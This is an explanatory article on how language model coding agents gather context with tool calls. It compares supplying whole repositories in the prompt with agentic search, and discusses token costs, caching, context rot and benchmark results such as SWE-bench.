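# Language model agents that fetch information with tool calls, and where they fail

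## How a language model agent fetches information with tool calls

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can draw on what it learned in training and on its prompt, the text it receives with a request. Training doesn't cover a company's private code or a bug that a user reported this morning, so that material has to reach the model through the prompt. If a person or a program chooses the relevant files and puts them in the prompt before the model starts, they are supplied context. Alternatively, the model receives only the task and a set of tools, such as a file search, and looks things up step by step. The material it finds this way is fetched context. A model that calls tools in a loop until it gives an answer, or until something stops it, is an agent. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues,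 2026) defines agents as "models using tools in loops".

Many of these agents work on software. A code repository holds a program's files and its commit history, which records every change to those files with its date, author and a short message. Many projects also keep issue threads, where users report faults and developers reply. Finding the cause of a bug can require searching the files, the commit history and the issue threads. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are agents that search these sources from a programmer's command line.

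### The cycle

A language model produces only text, so it cannot open a file or run a search itself. According to Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It writes a structured request, known as a tool call. A separate program, the harness, executes the call and returns the resulting text, known as the observation, to the model.

At the start the harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, the user's task and a description of every available tool. For a keyword search, which matches exact strings, the description can be as short as this:

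```json
{
  "name": "search_files",
  "description": "Finds every line in the repository's files that contains an exact string. Returns file names, line numbers and the matching lines. Does not cover issue threads or commit messages.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "text": {"type": "string", "description": "The string to find"}
    },
    "required": ["text"]
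  }
}
```

The model never receives the tool's code, so it can rely only on this description. Anthropic's *Define tools* ranks detailed descriptions as the most important factor in tool performance and advises developers to state what a tool does not return. The last sentence of the description above does this. Without it, a model could take an empty result as evidence that no issue mentions the string. Some developers also design the commands themselves for language models, as in SWE-agent, an early coding agent.

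To run a search, the model writes a call:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_02",
  "name": "search_files",
  "input": {"text": "too many columns"}
}
```

The harness reads the name and the argument, runs the search and appends the output to the context:

```
importer/reader.py:88:   raise ValueError(f"too many columns: {n} (limit {MAX_COLUMNS})")
tests/test_reader.py:41: assert "too many columns" in str(error)
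docs/errors.md:17:       "too many columns": the file has more columns than the importer accepts
```

The observation carries the same identifier as the call, so the model can match the two. If the tool fails, the harness returns the error message instead. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude models retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections before giving up. A harness can also keep a long result out of the context by writing it to a file and returning only the file's location. The agent must then make another call to read the result. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harnesses that do this from those that insert results directly into the context.

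The harness then calls the model again with everything so far, including the new observation. The model writes either another tool call or an answer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex repeats this until the model produces a message for the user and no further call. A run can also end because the model reaches its output limit or refuses the task, or because the harness enforces a step limit. The basic loop ends the search when the model stops calling tools, without checking whether the evidence is sufficient.

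### One bug from start to finish

In an invented example, a user asks the agent what caused the fault in issue 412 of a bookkeeping program. The agent can read an issue thread, run the keyword search described above, read a range of lines from a file, and list the commits that changed a given line.

1. The agent has to choose where to begin, and picks the issue thread. A user has written there that importing a bank statement stops with the message "too many columns: 13 (limit 12)". Another user adds that version 2.3 accepted the same file. The thread describes the fault without explaining it, so the agent goes on.
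2. Next it chooses what to search for. The full message would match nothing, because the program fills in the two numbers only when it runs. The agent searches for "too many columns" and gets the three files shown above. It has a location but no cause, and continues.
3. It chooses which file to open, and how much of it. The test and the documentation merely repeat the message, so the agent reads lines 70 to 95 of `importer/reader.py`. Line 74 sets the limit to 12. The agent could stop here: the answer that the program accepts at most twelve columns would be true, but it would not explain why version 2.3 accepted the file.
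4. The agent chooses to look up the history of line 74. A commit of 3 March changed the limit from 20 to 12, with the message "Reduce memory use on large imports, see #398".
5. It chooses to stop, and answers that this commit lowered the limit to save memory and that wider statements have failed since.

The agent may have stopped too early, because it never opened issue 398. If the developers agreed there to lower the limit only for previews, the commit contains a mistake that the agent's answer describes as a deliberate decision. The agent also did not check that version 2.3 was released before 3 March.

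Real runs follow much the same pattern. In *Agentic Repository Mining*, Härtel (2026) had agents sort commits, code-review comments and other repository material into categories, with a limit of 50 steps per run. In the run the paper prints, the agent inspects files, searches the code and examines the history before it chooses a category. It filters the files as it reads them, so only particular lines enter the context. Härtel stresses that each step depends on earlier results. For example, a search for one class may lead to a more important class that would have been hard to anticipate.

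### The formal picture

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put this dependence into a compact notation. In a slightly adapted form, let q be the task, a₁, a₂, … the agent's actions and o₁, o₂, … the observations they return. The agent picks its next action according to a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action:

π(aₜ | q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Everything to the right of the bar is the context: the task, the earlier calls and their results. Giving an answer is one of the possible actions, so the model decides whether to stop in the same way it decides where to look. Because the model samples from probabilities, two runs on the same task can take different routes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. On average, the most expensive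 of a model's four runs on an issue cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

Now let R be the repository, including its history and issues. Each observation is an excerpt from R that a tool call picked out. After T calls the agent has seen the union of these excerpts:

K = o₁ ∪ o₂ ∪ … ∪ o_T

K is a partial copy of the repository. In the example above, it consists of one issue thread, three matching lines, 26 lines of one file and one entry from the history. K has low recall if it lacks evidence that the answer needs, as when issue 398 was missing, and low precision if it includes a lot of material that the answer does not need.

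Supplied context is usually a partial copy too, but someone chooses its content before the model starts. An agent builds its copy as it goes, and each excerpt it reads influences which one it fetches next. The agent can therefore follow a lead, but an early misreading can also affect everything it looks at afterwards.

### Where the cycle came from

Yao and colleagues interleaved reasoning and acting in a method they named ReAct. Language models could already write out chains of reasoning, but without access to outside information, and other systems had models choose actions with little written reasoning. In ReAct, the model could write a "thought" before an action. The thought changed nothing in the outside world, but it stayed in the context and could guide later steps. To answer questions using Wikipedia, the model had three actions: search for an article, look up a string in it, and finish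 with an answer. The model, Google's PaLM-540B from 2022, learned the format from a few worked examples in its prompt.

The early results were mixed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require more than one Wikipedia passage, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without lookups. On Fever, a fact-checking test, it scored 60.9%, against 58.9% without thoughts and 56.3% without lookups. The best scores, 35.1% on HotpotQA and 64.6% on Fever, came from methods that switched between lookups and a majority vote over answers from memory. Yao and colleagues also examined a sample of failed HotpotQA runs. In 23% of them, the search had returned nothing useful. Another 47% contained reasoning errors, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

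*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined AlfWorld, a text game of household tasks on which ReAct had done especially well. It attributed this performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, hurt the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but it applies less to today's agents, which learn to use tools during training. Anthropic, for example, has optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools for shell commands and file editing. The ReAct cycle is still in use, and Sen and colleagues call ReAct the most widely adopted pattern for harnesses that developers build themselves.

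### What a search costs in tokens

The model keeps no memory between calls. As Härtel explains, it predicts the next token solely from the context it receives, so each time the harness calls the model, it has to resend the instructions, the task, and all earlier tool calls and observations.

Suppose the prompt has 5,000 tokens and the agent makes ten tool calls, each of which returns 2,000. The first model call processes 5,000 tokens, the second 7,000, the third 9,000, and so on up to the eleventh, which processes 25,000 and produces the answer. The total is

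11 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55,000 + 110,000 = 165,000 input tokens,

although the final context holds only 25,000. (The model's own calls and thoughts also join the context; the sum leaves them out.) With a prompt of p tokens and n observations of m tokens each, the total is (n + 1)p + m·n(n + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the number of steps. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, report that current agents routinely make 30 to 50 or more tool calls in a session. At fifty calls the total in this example comes to about 2.8 million input tokens, for a final context of 105,000.

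A single call that receives an entire repository of 800,000 tokens processes nearly five times as many tokens as the ten-step search, but less than a third as many as the fifty-step search. The repository must fit into the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at one call. In *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (March 2026), Anthropic announced a window of one million tokens for those two models, with the same price per token for long requests as for short ones. However, a model's accuracy can fall as its context grows, an effect known as context rot.

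With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. An agent's requests suit this well because the harness normally only adds text to the end. Bolin writes that with caching, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. Any change to the earlier text breaks the match. The Codex team once lost cache hits because its harness listed some tools in an inconsistent order. Compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary, also breaks the match from the point where the summary begins.

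The prices in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* make it possible to work out the bill. Writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of that price on most models. In the ten-step search, the provider writes each of the 25,000 tokens once and reads the other 140,000 from the cache. The run then costs as much as 31,250 + 14,000 = 45,250 ordinary input tokens, or 27% of the uncached figure. For Claude Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens, the input costs are:

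| One question about the repository | Input tokens processed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step search, no caching | 165,000 | $0.83 |
| Ten-step search, with caching | 165,000 | $0.23 |
| Whole repository in one call, no caching | 800,000 | $4.00 |
| Whole repository, already in the cache | 800,000 | $0.40 |

The last row applies only to later questions about an unchanged repository. By default the cache expires after five minutes, though each use renews it. On Anthropic's newest models, reading the whole repository from the cache can cost less than searching it. Cached text costs a fortieth of the input price to read on Claude Fable 5.2. If the model's context window can hold a repository of 800,000 tokens, reading it from the cache costs as much as 20,000 ordinary input tokens per question, compared with 34,750 for the ten-step search. However, the initial cache write costs as much as a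 million ordinary tokens, and it takes about 67 questions to recover that cost.

Lumer and colleagues gave research agents a 10,000-token set of instructions and a web search tool, and found that the best form of caching cut costs by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Most of the saving came from caching the fixed instructions. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, caching the whole context lengthened the wait for the first token of a response by 8.8%. Bai and colleagues found that fixing a GitHub issue took on average over a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about a coding problem. In a closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent used about 30% of its steps to explore the code. Cache reads were the largest expense in every phase, even though an output token from that model costs fifty times as much as a cached one. This is because reads come to cost more than writes as the number of steps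 grows. In the arithmetic above, writing to the cache costs more than reading from it in the ten-step search, but by fifty steps the reads cost twice as much as the writes.

A harness that trims what the tools return can make an agent more expensive to run. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on tokens, cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again.

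### Four designs

Designers of these systems disagree about how to get the needed material into the context, and four designs have emerged. The first supplies the material in advance, which removes the search steps but lengthens the prompt and requires someone to select the right material beforehand. The second gives the agent simple search tools. The prompt starts short and each step reads the current repository, but the agent may need many steps. The third uses a prebuilt index, which is meant to shorten the search. The index supports semantic search, which retrieves passages whose numerical representations are close to that of the query, so a question can find the right code without sharing a word with it. The fourth delegates the search to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. The subagent does the reading and returns only a short result, so the main agent does not have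 to carry every observation through its later calls.

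## The case for supplying context in advance

All the files in a repository are available before a coding agent starts work. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to move around to learn what is there, but a coding agent searches only because its designers chose to show it a few files at a time. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) use this difference to argue for supplying context in advance. They cite an estimate that 98% of GitHub repositories fit in a two-million-token context window, and ask how much worse a system would perform if one long prompt replaced the search.

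An agent answers from K, the excerpts it fetched, and K may lack something essential. A model that receives all of R has perfect recall by definition. In the bookkeeping example, issue 398 would have been in the prompt from the beginning, so the model could not have stopped before opening it. There would also be no long series of steps over which errors could compound. Precision is low, though, because almost everything in the prompt is irrelevant to any one question. The argument holds only if a model can pick the few lines it needs out of a million tokens at least as reliably as an agent can find them by searching.

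### The whole repository in one prompt

Jiang and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues from 12 Python repositories. For each issue, the model has to write a patch (a set of code edits), which counts as correct if it passes the issue's unit tests. Their main model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, accepts two million tokens, but the whole repository fitted into that window for only 21.2% of the tasks. Removing test files, files in other languages, comments and embedded documentation raised the share to 85.0%. For the remaining tasks, the model first ranked the files by likely relevance, using only the directory listing and the issue text, and a program then added files in that order until the window was full. The prompt included the files that needed editing 98.8% of the time.

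A single request then asked the model to restate the relevant code, reason through the fix in steps and write the edits. Restating copies the important passages next to where the model writes its answer. On a sample of 100 tasks, leaving out the restatement lowered the success rate from 32% to 28%, and leaving out the step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 9%.

For the headline results, the model wrote eight patches for each issue, and the system chose one using tests and a majority vote. Jiang and colleagues compared these results with those of two other systems. Agentless (Xia and colleagues, 2024) is a fixed pipeline that selects code and passes it to the model, and it also produced eight patches. CodeAct, from the open-source OpenHands project, is an agent.

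| Issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified | Repository in the prompt | Agentless | CodeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6% (six files chosen by Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 45.2% | 58.0% |

With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the long prompt beat both Agentless and CodeAct, even though Jiang and colleagues had adapted Agentless to that model. The comparison with CodeAct is less even, because CodeAct's patches were not selected from eight candidates. Without test-based selection, the long prompt resolved 32% of the 100 sampled tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 51% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the method does not depend entirely on picking the best of several attempts. However, an agent had the highest score in the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not fit a whole repository in its context window, and it scored higher when it searched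 for files itself than when Gemini chose them.

The experiment also shows that a model can fail to identify the relevant code even when it is in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to read the reduced repository and name the six files most likely to need editing. It missed on 75 of the 500 tasks, although the right files were almost always in the prompt. Agentless missed on 88, so reading everything helped, but the model still had to find the right code itself. The order of the files also mattered. In prompts of a million tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro resolved 32% of the sampled tasks when the relevant files came first and 26% when they came last.

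An average task cost $2.60 with this method, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. Jiang and colleagues estimate that caching would cut this to about $0.73 for later questions about the same code. However, the benchmark's tasks use different versions of each repository, which would prevent many cache hits.

The "whole repository" prompts also contained only current code, without tests, commit history or issue threads, so a model could not have used them to answer the question about the column limit. Härtel has compared supplied and fetched context on material of that kind. Even after the removals, the code averaged about 1.4 million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts only one million, so for that model the file ranking must have excluded part of many repositories.

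Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with a frontier model from 2026. In the closest later test, which is smaller, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) placed all the relevant files in prompts of 64,000 tokens and asked for a patch in one attempt. They concluded in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* that models can use much less context than their nominal limit. They also found that successful agent runs typically stay under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and that longer runs succeed less often. In their view, agents succeed by dividing a task into steps that each need little context. The correlation between run length and failure only weakly supports this, because a difficult issue can make a run both longer and more likely to fail.

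### Context rot

The main objection to long prompts is context rot, which Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) measured in 18 models. In one experiment, the models answered 306 questions about long chat histories, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model family did clearly better with the short version. Chroma sells retrieval tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The long version also required the models to find the relevant parts, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of length alone. Some of the gap came from Claude models declining to answer when they were unsure.

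Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate finding information from using it. They put irrelevant essays between the body of a problem and its final question, then checked whether the model could recite the problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions exactly, but its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24.2%. Across five models and several kinds of task, they report losses of 13.9% to 85%. Accuracy fell even when they replaced the essays with blank space, and when they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it.

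The losses varied widely between models, though. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 3.1 percentage points on a set of short programming problems and Gemini lost 1.8. Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When GPT-4o first recited the evidence and then answered from that shorter text, its score on a long-context benchmark rose by up to 4%. Jiang and colleagues' restatement step works similarly.

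Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length itself is to blame, at least for finding information. The argument starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it produces the next one. If the evidence has the attention score s* and every other token j has a score sⱼ, the share of attention that goes to the evidence is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

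If the evidence contributes 1,000 to this sum, a thousand unrelated tokens that contribute 0.1 each leave it with 1,000 / 1,100, or 91% of the attention. Two near-copies that contribute 900 each leave it with only 1,000 / 2,800, or 36%. A few similar passages can therefore take more attention away from the evidence than a large amount of unrelated text.

To test this, Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked for the code. When the rest of the context was neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of the questions correctly at every length. When it consisted of similar statements, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The contradictions caused most of this drop. In shorter contexts, five models answered 97% to 100% of questions correctly if no statement contradicted the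 evidence, and 25% to 52% if at least one did.

Liu also questions the masking experiment because hiding the filler leaves a long gap between token positions, which models do not encounter in training. In Liu's retrieval task, masked filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler left visible did not lower it at all. This weakens the evidence that length alone has an effect, but does not eliminate it. In the same study, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered a small model's score on exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0%. The retrieval results come from an artificial task and from models with at most three billion parameters, far smaller than those that power coding agents.

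If Liu's explanation carries over to larger models, a whole repository is poorly suited to a prompt, because code contains many near-copies, such as functions with the same name, parallel modules, and tests that repeat the strings they check. Adding the commit history would make this worse. In the bookkeeping program, the history gives the same limit as both 20 and 12, which is the kind of contradiction that hurt performance in Liu's test.

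*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on real bugs. Each prompt contained an issue, the files the developers had changed to fix it, and enough randomly chosen files from the same repository to reach a given length. A second test consisted of multiple-choice questions about complete repositories.

| Length of prompt (tokens) | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
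|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bugs fixed | 29% | 19% | 15% | 3% | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, bugs fixed | 1% | 6% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, bugs fixed | 23% | 25% | 22% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions answered | 75% | 71% | 72% | 68% | 68% | 70% |

As length increased, performance declined much less on questions about code than on repairs, perhaps because a patch fails if any detail is wrong. The decline on repairs may partly reflect harder tasks, since Rando and colleagues used a different set of 100 issues at each length.

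Defenders of long prompts reply that models are improving, and the table offers some support for this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lost most of its ability to fix bugs by 256,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had lost none at that length. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar jump, from 32% to 51% on the same 100 tasks, just by replacing Gemini 1.5 Pro with its successor. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also declined beyond 256,000 tokens. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that fact-checking accuracy was generally lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, although Qwen3-32B varied little. None of these studies covers the frontier models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much context rot remains in them.

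Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 7% of bugs at a million tokens in one study and 51% in the other, but the studies used different tasks and prompts. Rando and colleagues gave no extra guidance and asked for a patch file with line numbers, whereas Jiang and colleagues asked for reasoning first and accepted edits in a simpler search-and-replace format. Without the reasoning step, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 9% in Jiang's sample, close to its 5% in the table. Low scores on long prompts may therefore be partly due to how the models were asked to answer.

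### Supplying only a part

A designer who accepts the objection can still supply context in advance, but less of it. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) gave models the right files for each bug and varied only their form. On 70 tasks, compressed versions did as well as whole files while using between a quarter and a third of the tokens. However, the form of compression matters. In a related test, source code was enough to answer 60% of questions, while summaries in ordinary language were enough for only about 9%, whether a frontier model or a very small one had written them. The designer still has to work out which files are the right ones.

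**A fixed pipeline.** Agentless chooses context in a fixed sequence of steps. The model names suspicious files from the issue text, a semantic search proposes others, and the pipeline narrows these down to particular pieces of code. The model then writes patches from the selected code, and the pipeline picks one using tests and a vote. The model cannot ask for another file at any point. This design was strong in 2024. Jiang and colleagues report that with GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 36.2% of SWE-bench Verified and CodeAct 30.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CodeAct led by almost 13 points. One likely reason is that developers now train models to use search tools, which a fixed pipeline doesn't give them. The pipeline was also brittle. When Jiang and colleagues first ran it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, it resolved only 11.0% of the issues because its programs could not parse the model's output.

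**Instruction files.** Many developers now write a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the prompt at the start of every run. It usually describes the repository's layout and explains how to build and test the program. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, and several coding agents can generate it. To test whether these files help, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 300 established tasks and 138 new ones from repositories whose developers had written such a file.

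Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The increase in the cost of a run was clearer, at 20% to 23% with generated files and up to 19% with developers' files.

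The agents did follow the instructions. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and they ran more tests and read more files. But the descriptions of the repository did not help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps. An agent can list the directories in one call, so an overview written before anyone knows the task adds little. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that an agent could not otherwise discover, such as unusual conventions. They measured only whether the code worked, so they would not have detected an improvement in its style. They also used only Python, a language that models handle well.

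**Enriched issue statements.** A system can also prepare material after it knows the task. *CodeScout* (Suri, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a pipeline that runs before the agent. The pipeline maps the repository's classes, functions and imports, and a model selects up to 15 places that might matter. The model examines the code at each place, scores its relevance and suggests possible causes. The pipeline then discards the low-scoring results and rewrites the issue to include steps to reproduce the fault, places to look and ideas for a fix. The agent receives the rewritten issue and can still search as usual.

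| Issues resolved with SWE-agent | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original issue | 114 | 194 | 183 |
| Enriched issue | 125 | 209 | 207 |
| Enriched, without the relevance filter | 116 | 190 | 190 |
| Agent told to enrich the issue during its run | 109 | 177 | 158 |

All three models improved. Without the filter, most of the gain disappeared, and GPT-5-mini did worse than with the original issue. Asking the agent to do the same analysis during its own run made every model do worse. Suri and colleagues take this as evidence that the analysis works best as a separate stage.

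Some of the benefit probably comes from the rewriting model's ideas about the fix rather than from better context. When Qwen3 Coder rewrote the issues for DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek R1 resolved 164 of them, up from 108, by far the largest improvement in the study. Qwen3 Coder still resolved more by itself from the original issues, so a team with access to the stronger model would do better to let it fix the bugs.

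**Earlier work.** Repositories often have related bugs, so a record of one repair may help with the next. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Context Bench*, collected 376 tasks that were linked to earlier ones through references between issues and code changes. They had Claude Code attempt the earlier tasks and saved both the full runs and the short summaries at the end of them. On a subset of 99 tasks, they then gave an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 different parts of this record:

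| Material from earlier tasks | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 26.3% |
| Full run of the related task | 27.3% |
| Summary of the related task | 34.3% |
| All full runs, agent chooses | 26.3% |
| All summaries, agent chooses | 22.2% |

Supplying the full run, which averaged about 25,600 tokens, barely helped, while the agent resolved eight more issues with a summary of about 217 tokens. This is consistent with the poor results for summaries of source code. An agent needs the exact text of the code it is going to edit, but it can learn from a summary of an earlier repair which files to open and what went wrong there, and then open those files to read the code.

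Across all 376 tasks, the right summary raised the success rates of five agents by 1.1 to 5.3 points and reduced their token use by 14% to 28%. These figures are close to a best case. For at least 113 of the tasks, the same code change had resolved both the new issue and the earlier one, so the summary could describe an attempt at the fix the agent was looking for. Zhu and colleagues also selected the summary using links they had identified by hand. When the agent had to choose for itself, in a test of 99 tasks, it retrieved the matching summary in only 36% of them and resolved four fewer issues than it did without summaries. With so few tasks, that drop could be chance, but the summaries no longer improved the agent's results.

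## The case for letting the agent search with simple tools

Anyone who supplies context in advance has to predict what a task will need. The developers of Claude Code and of Cline, an open-source coding agent, instead let the agent choose most of its own context. It can list files, search them for exact strings and read the ones that look relevant. Both teams had experience with other retrieval methods. Early versions of Claude Code used a prebuilt index, and Cline's head of AI, Nik Pash, had built a popular open-source project for retrieving documents.

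### Why these developers gave up indexes

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) explains the reasoning behind "just in time" context, in which the agent starts with lightweight references, such as file paths, stored queries and web links, and loads their content only when it needs it. The agent can learn from the references before opening anything. For example, a file named `test_utils.py` in a folder of tests probably has a different purpose from a file of the same name in `src/core_logic`. File sizes hint at complexity and timestamps at relevance, so each result helps the agent decide where to look next.

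Claude Code combines agent search with supplied context. Any CLAUDE.md files go into the context at the start, and the agent finds the rest by searching for file names and keywords. Anthropic suggests that this mix might suit fields such as law and finance better, because their material changes less often.

One argument for searching the files directly is that the agent sees the developer's current copy, including edits made a minute ago. An index is a snapshot that goes out of date as a busy team changes the code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) describes an index that returns a function the team renamed two weeks earlier, with no sign that the result is outdated.

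Exact matching also suits code, because programming languages require programmers to spell a name the same way each time they use it. In the bookkeeping program, a search for `MAX_COLUMNS` would find every use of the column limit except in the rare code that refers to it by another name.

Simple search tools also avoid the work of building, storing and protecting an index. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave this as a reason for not using one in Latent Space's May 2025 podcast *Claude Code*. He said that an index has to be stored somewhere, that an attacker could break into the company hosting it, and that Anthropic did not want to upload its own code to a third party. Cline gives the same reason for not using an index in its agent. The benefit is limited for users of a hosted model, though, because the model's provider still receives every excerpt the agent reads.

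Finally, each result can redirect the search. Cline's example is a request to add error handling to a payment function. An index might return passages about payments and errors but miss the team's own error-handling framework. An agent that opens the function and follows its imports would reach that framework. This advantage does not depend on keyword search, however, since an agent could also query an index several times and change direction after each result. Pinecone, which sells such indexes, proposed this to Pash. In the interview jxnl.co's *Why I Stopped Using RAG for Coding Agents (And You Should Too)*, Pash dismissed the idea as extra complexity on top of an outdated method. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, here means retrieving passages from an index by semantic search.)

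The developers' statements are weak evidence that agents find more by searching with simple tools. Cherny told Latent Space that letting the agent search had outperformed everything else "by a lot". When asked for a benchmark, Cherny mentioned some internal ones but said the judgment was "mostly vibes". The index in that comparison used an off-the-shelf product, so a better index might have performed better. hamel.dev's *Is RAG dead?* (2025) concludes more narrowly that simple semantic search often fails on code. An agent running keyword searches is still retrieving context, so the dispute is about how to retrieve it.

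### SWE-agent in 2024

The best published measurements of how search tools affect an agent come from *SWE-agent*, an early system. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) observed that programmers work better with a good code editor than with a bare command line, and asked whether language models would also benefit from an interface designed for them. Their agent had special commands for finding files, searching for strings, viewing part of a file and editing a range of lines, and it could still use ordinary Linux commands.

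They tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues, and then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Version of the agent | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
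| All earlier observations stay in the context | 15.0% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Linux shell only | 11.0% |

The special interface resolved 21 more issues than the shell alone. Some of the smaller differences, such as the seven issues the search commands account for, could be chance. The same model resolved 2.7% of the issues when a program ranked the files by keyword, supplied the best matches and asked for a patch in one attempt. That method cost $0.13 per resolved issue, compared with $1.67 for SWE-agent.

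Searching step by step was therefore worthwhile, but the agent did worse with a badly designed search tool than with none. When the tool showed matches one at a time, the agent tended to look through all of them, which could use up its budget or context window.

### A shell or a set of special tools

In 2025 the same group built mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line. The agent itself is about 100 lines of Python. According to Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), it does not use the models' built-in format for tool calls. Instead, the harness extracts a command from the model's text and runs it.

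PyPI's *Nano SWE Agent*, the project description, reports that mini-SWE-agent resolves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified. Its makers write that much of their earlier work on special tools is "not needed at all" to build a useful agent with more capable models, and they recommend the small agent as the default. The 74% and SWE-agent's 18% come from different models and different sets of issues, so comparing them doesn't show how much the tools matter today. The 74% result does show that a strong model can resolve most of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without special tools. The SWE-bench team now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare language models, so that differences in scores reflect the models and not the harnesses.

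A shell has the advantage that the agent can combine commands:

```
grep -rl "MAX_COLUMNS" importer/ | xargs git log --oneline -5 --
```

This line finds the files in one folder that mention the column limit and lists the last five commits that changed any of them. With special tools, the agent would need one call for the search and at least one more for the history. With a shell, the model also doesn't have to choose between similar tools. Anthropic lists oversized tool sets among the most common failures it sees, and argues that if an engineer can't say which tool fits a situation, an agent can't be expected to do better.

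Special tools give the developer more control. Pash told jxnl.co that Cline kept them because they allow custom displays and precise permissions and leave less room for error. He thought Cline might eventually use only the terminal, though. A shell command can do almost anything, including deleting files, so the harness needs another way to decide which commands are safe. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks each command against the user's instructions.

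Claude Code has also moved toward simpler tools. In July 2026, its developers told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that they had removed the dedicated tools for keyword and file-name search and now let the model use the shell instead. They kept the editing tool mainly because it lets the harness show each change to the user for approval. The team described tool design as "more of an art" than a science. They had also cut the general instructions by 80% for their most advanced models, while older models still receive the full version, so the right amount of guidance depends on the model.

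Willison quotes similar advice from OpenAI for GPT-5.6. In a sample of the company's internal coding tests, shorter instructions raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut token use by 41% to 66%.

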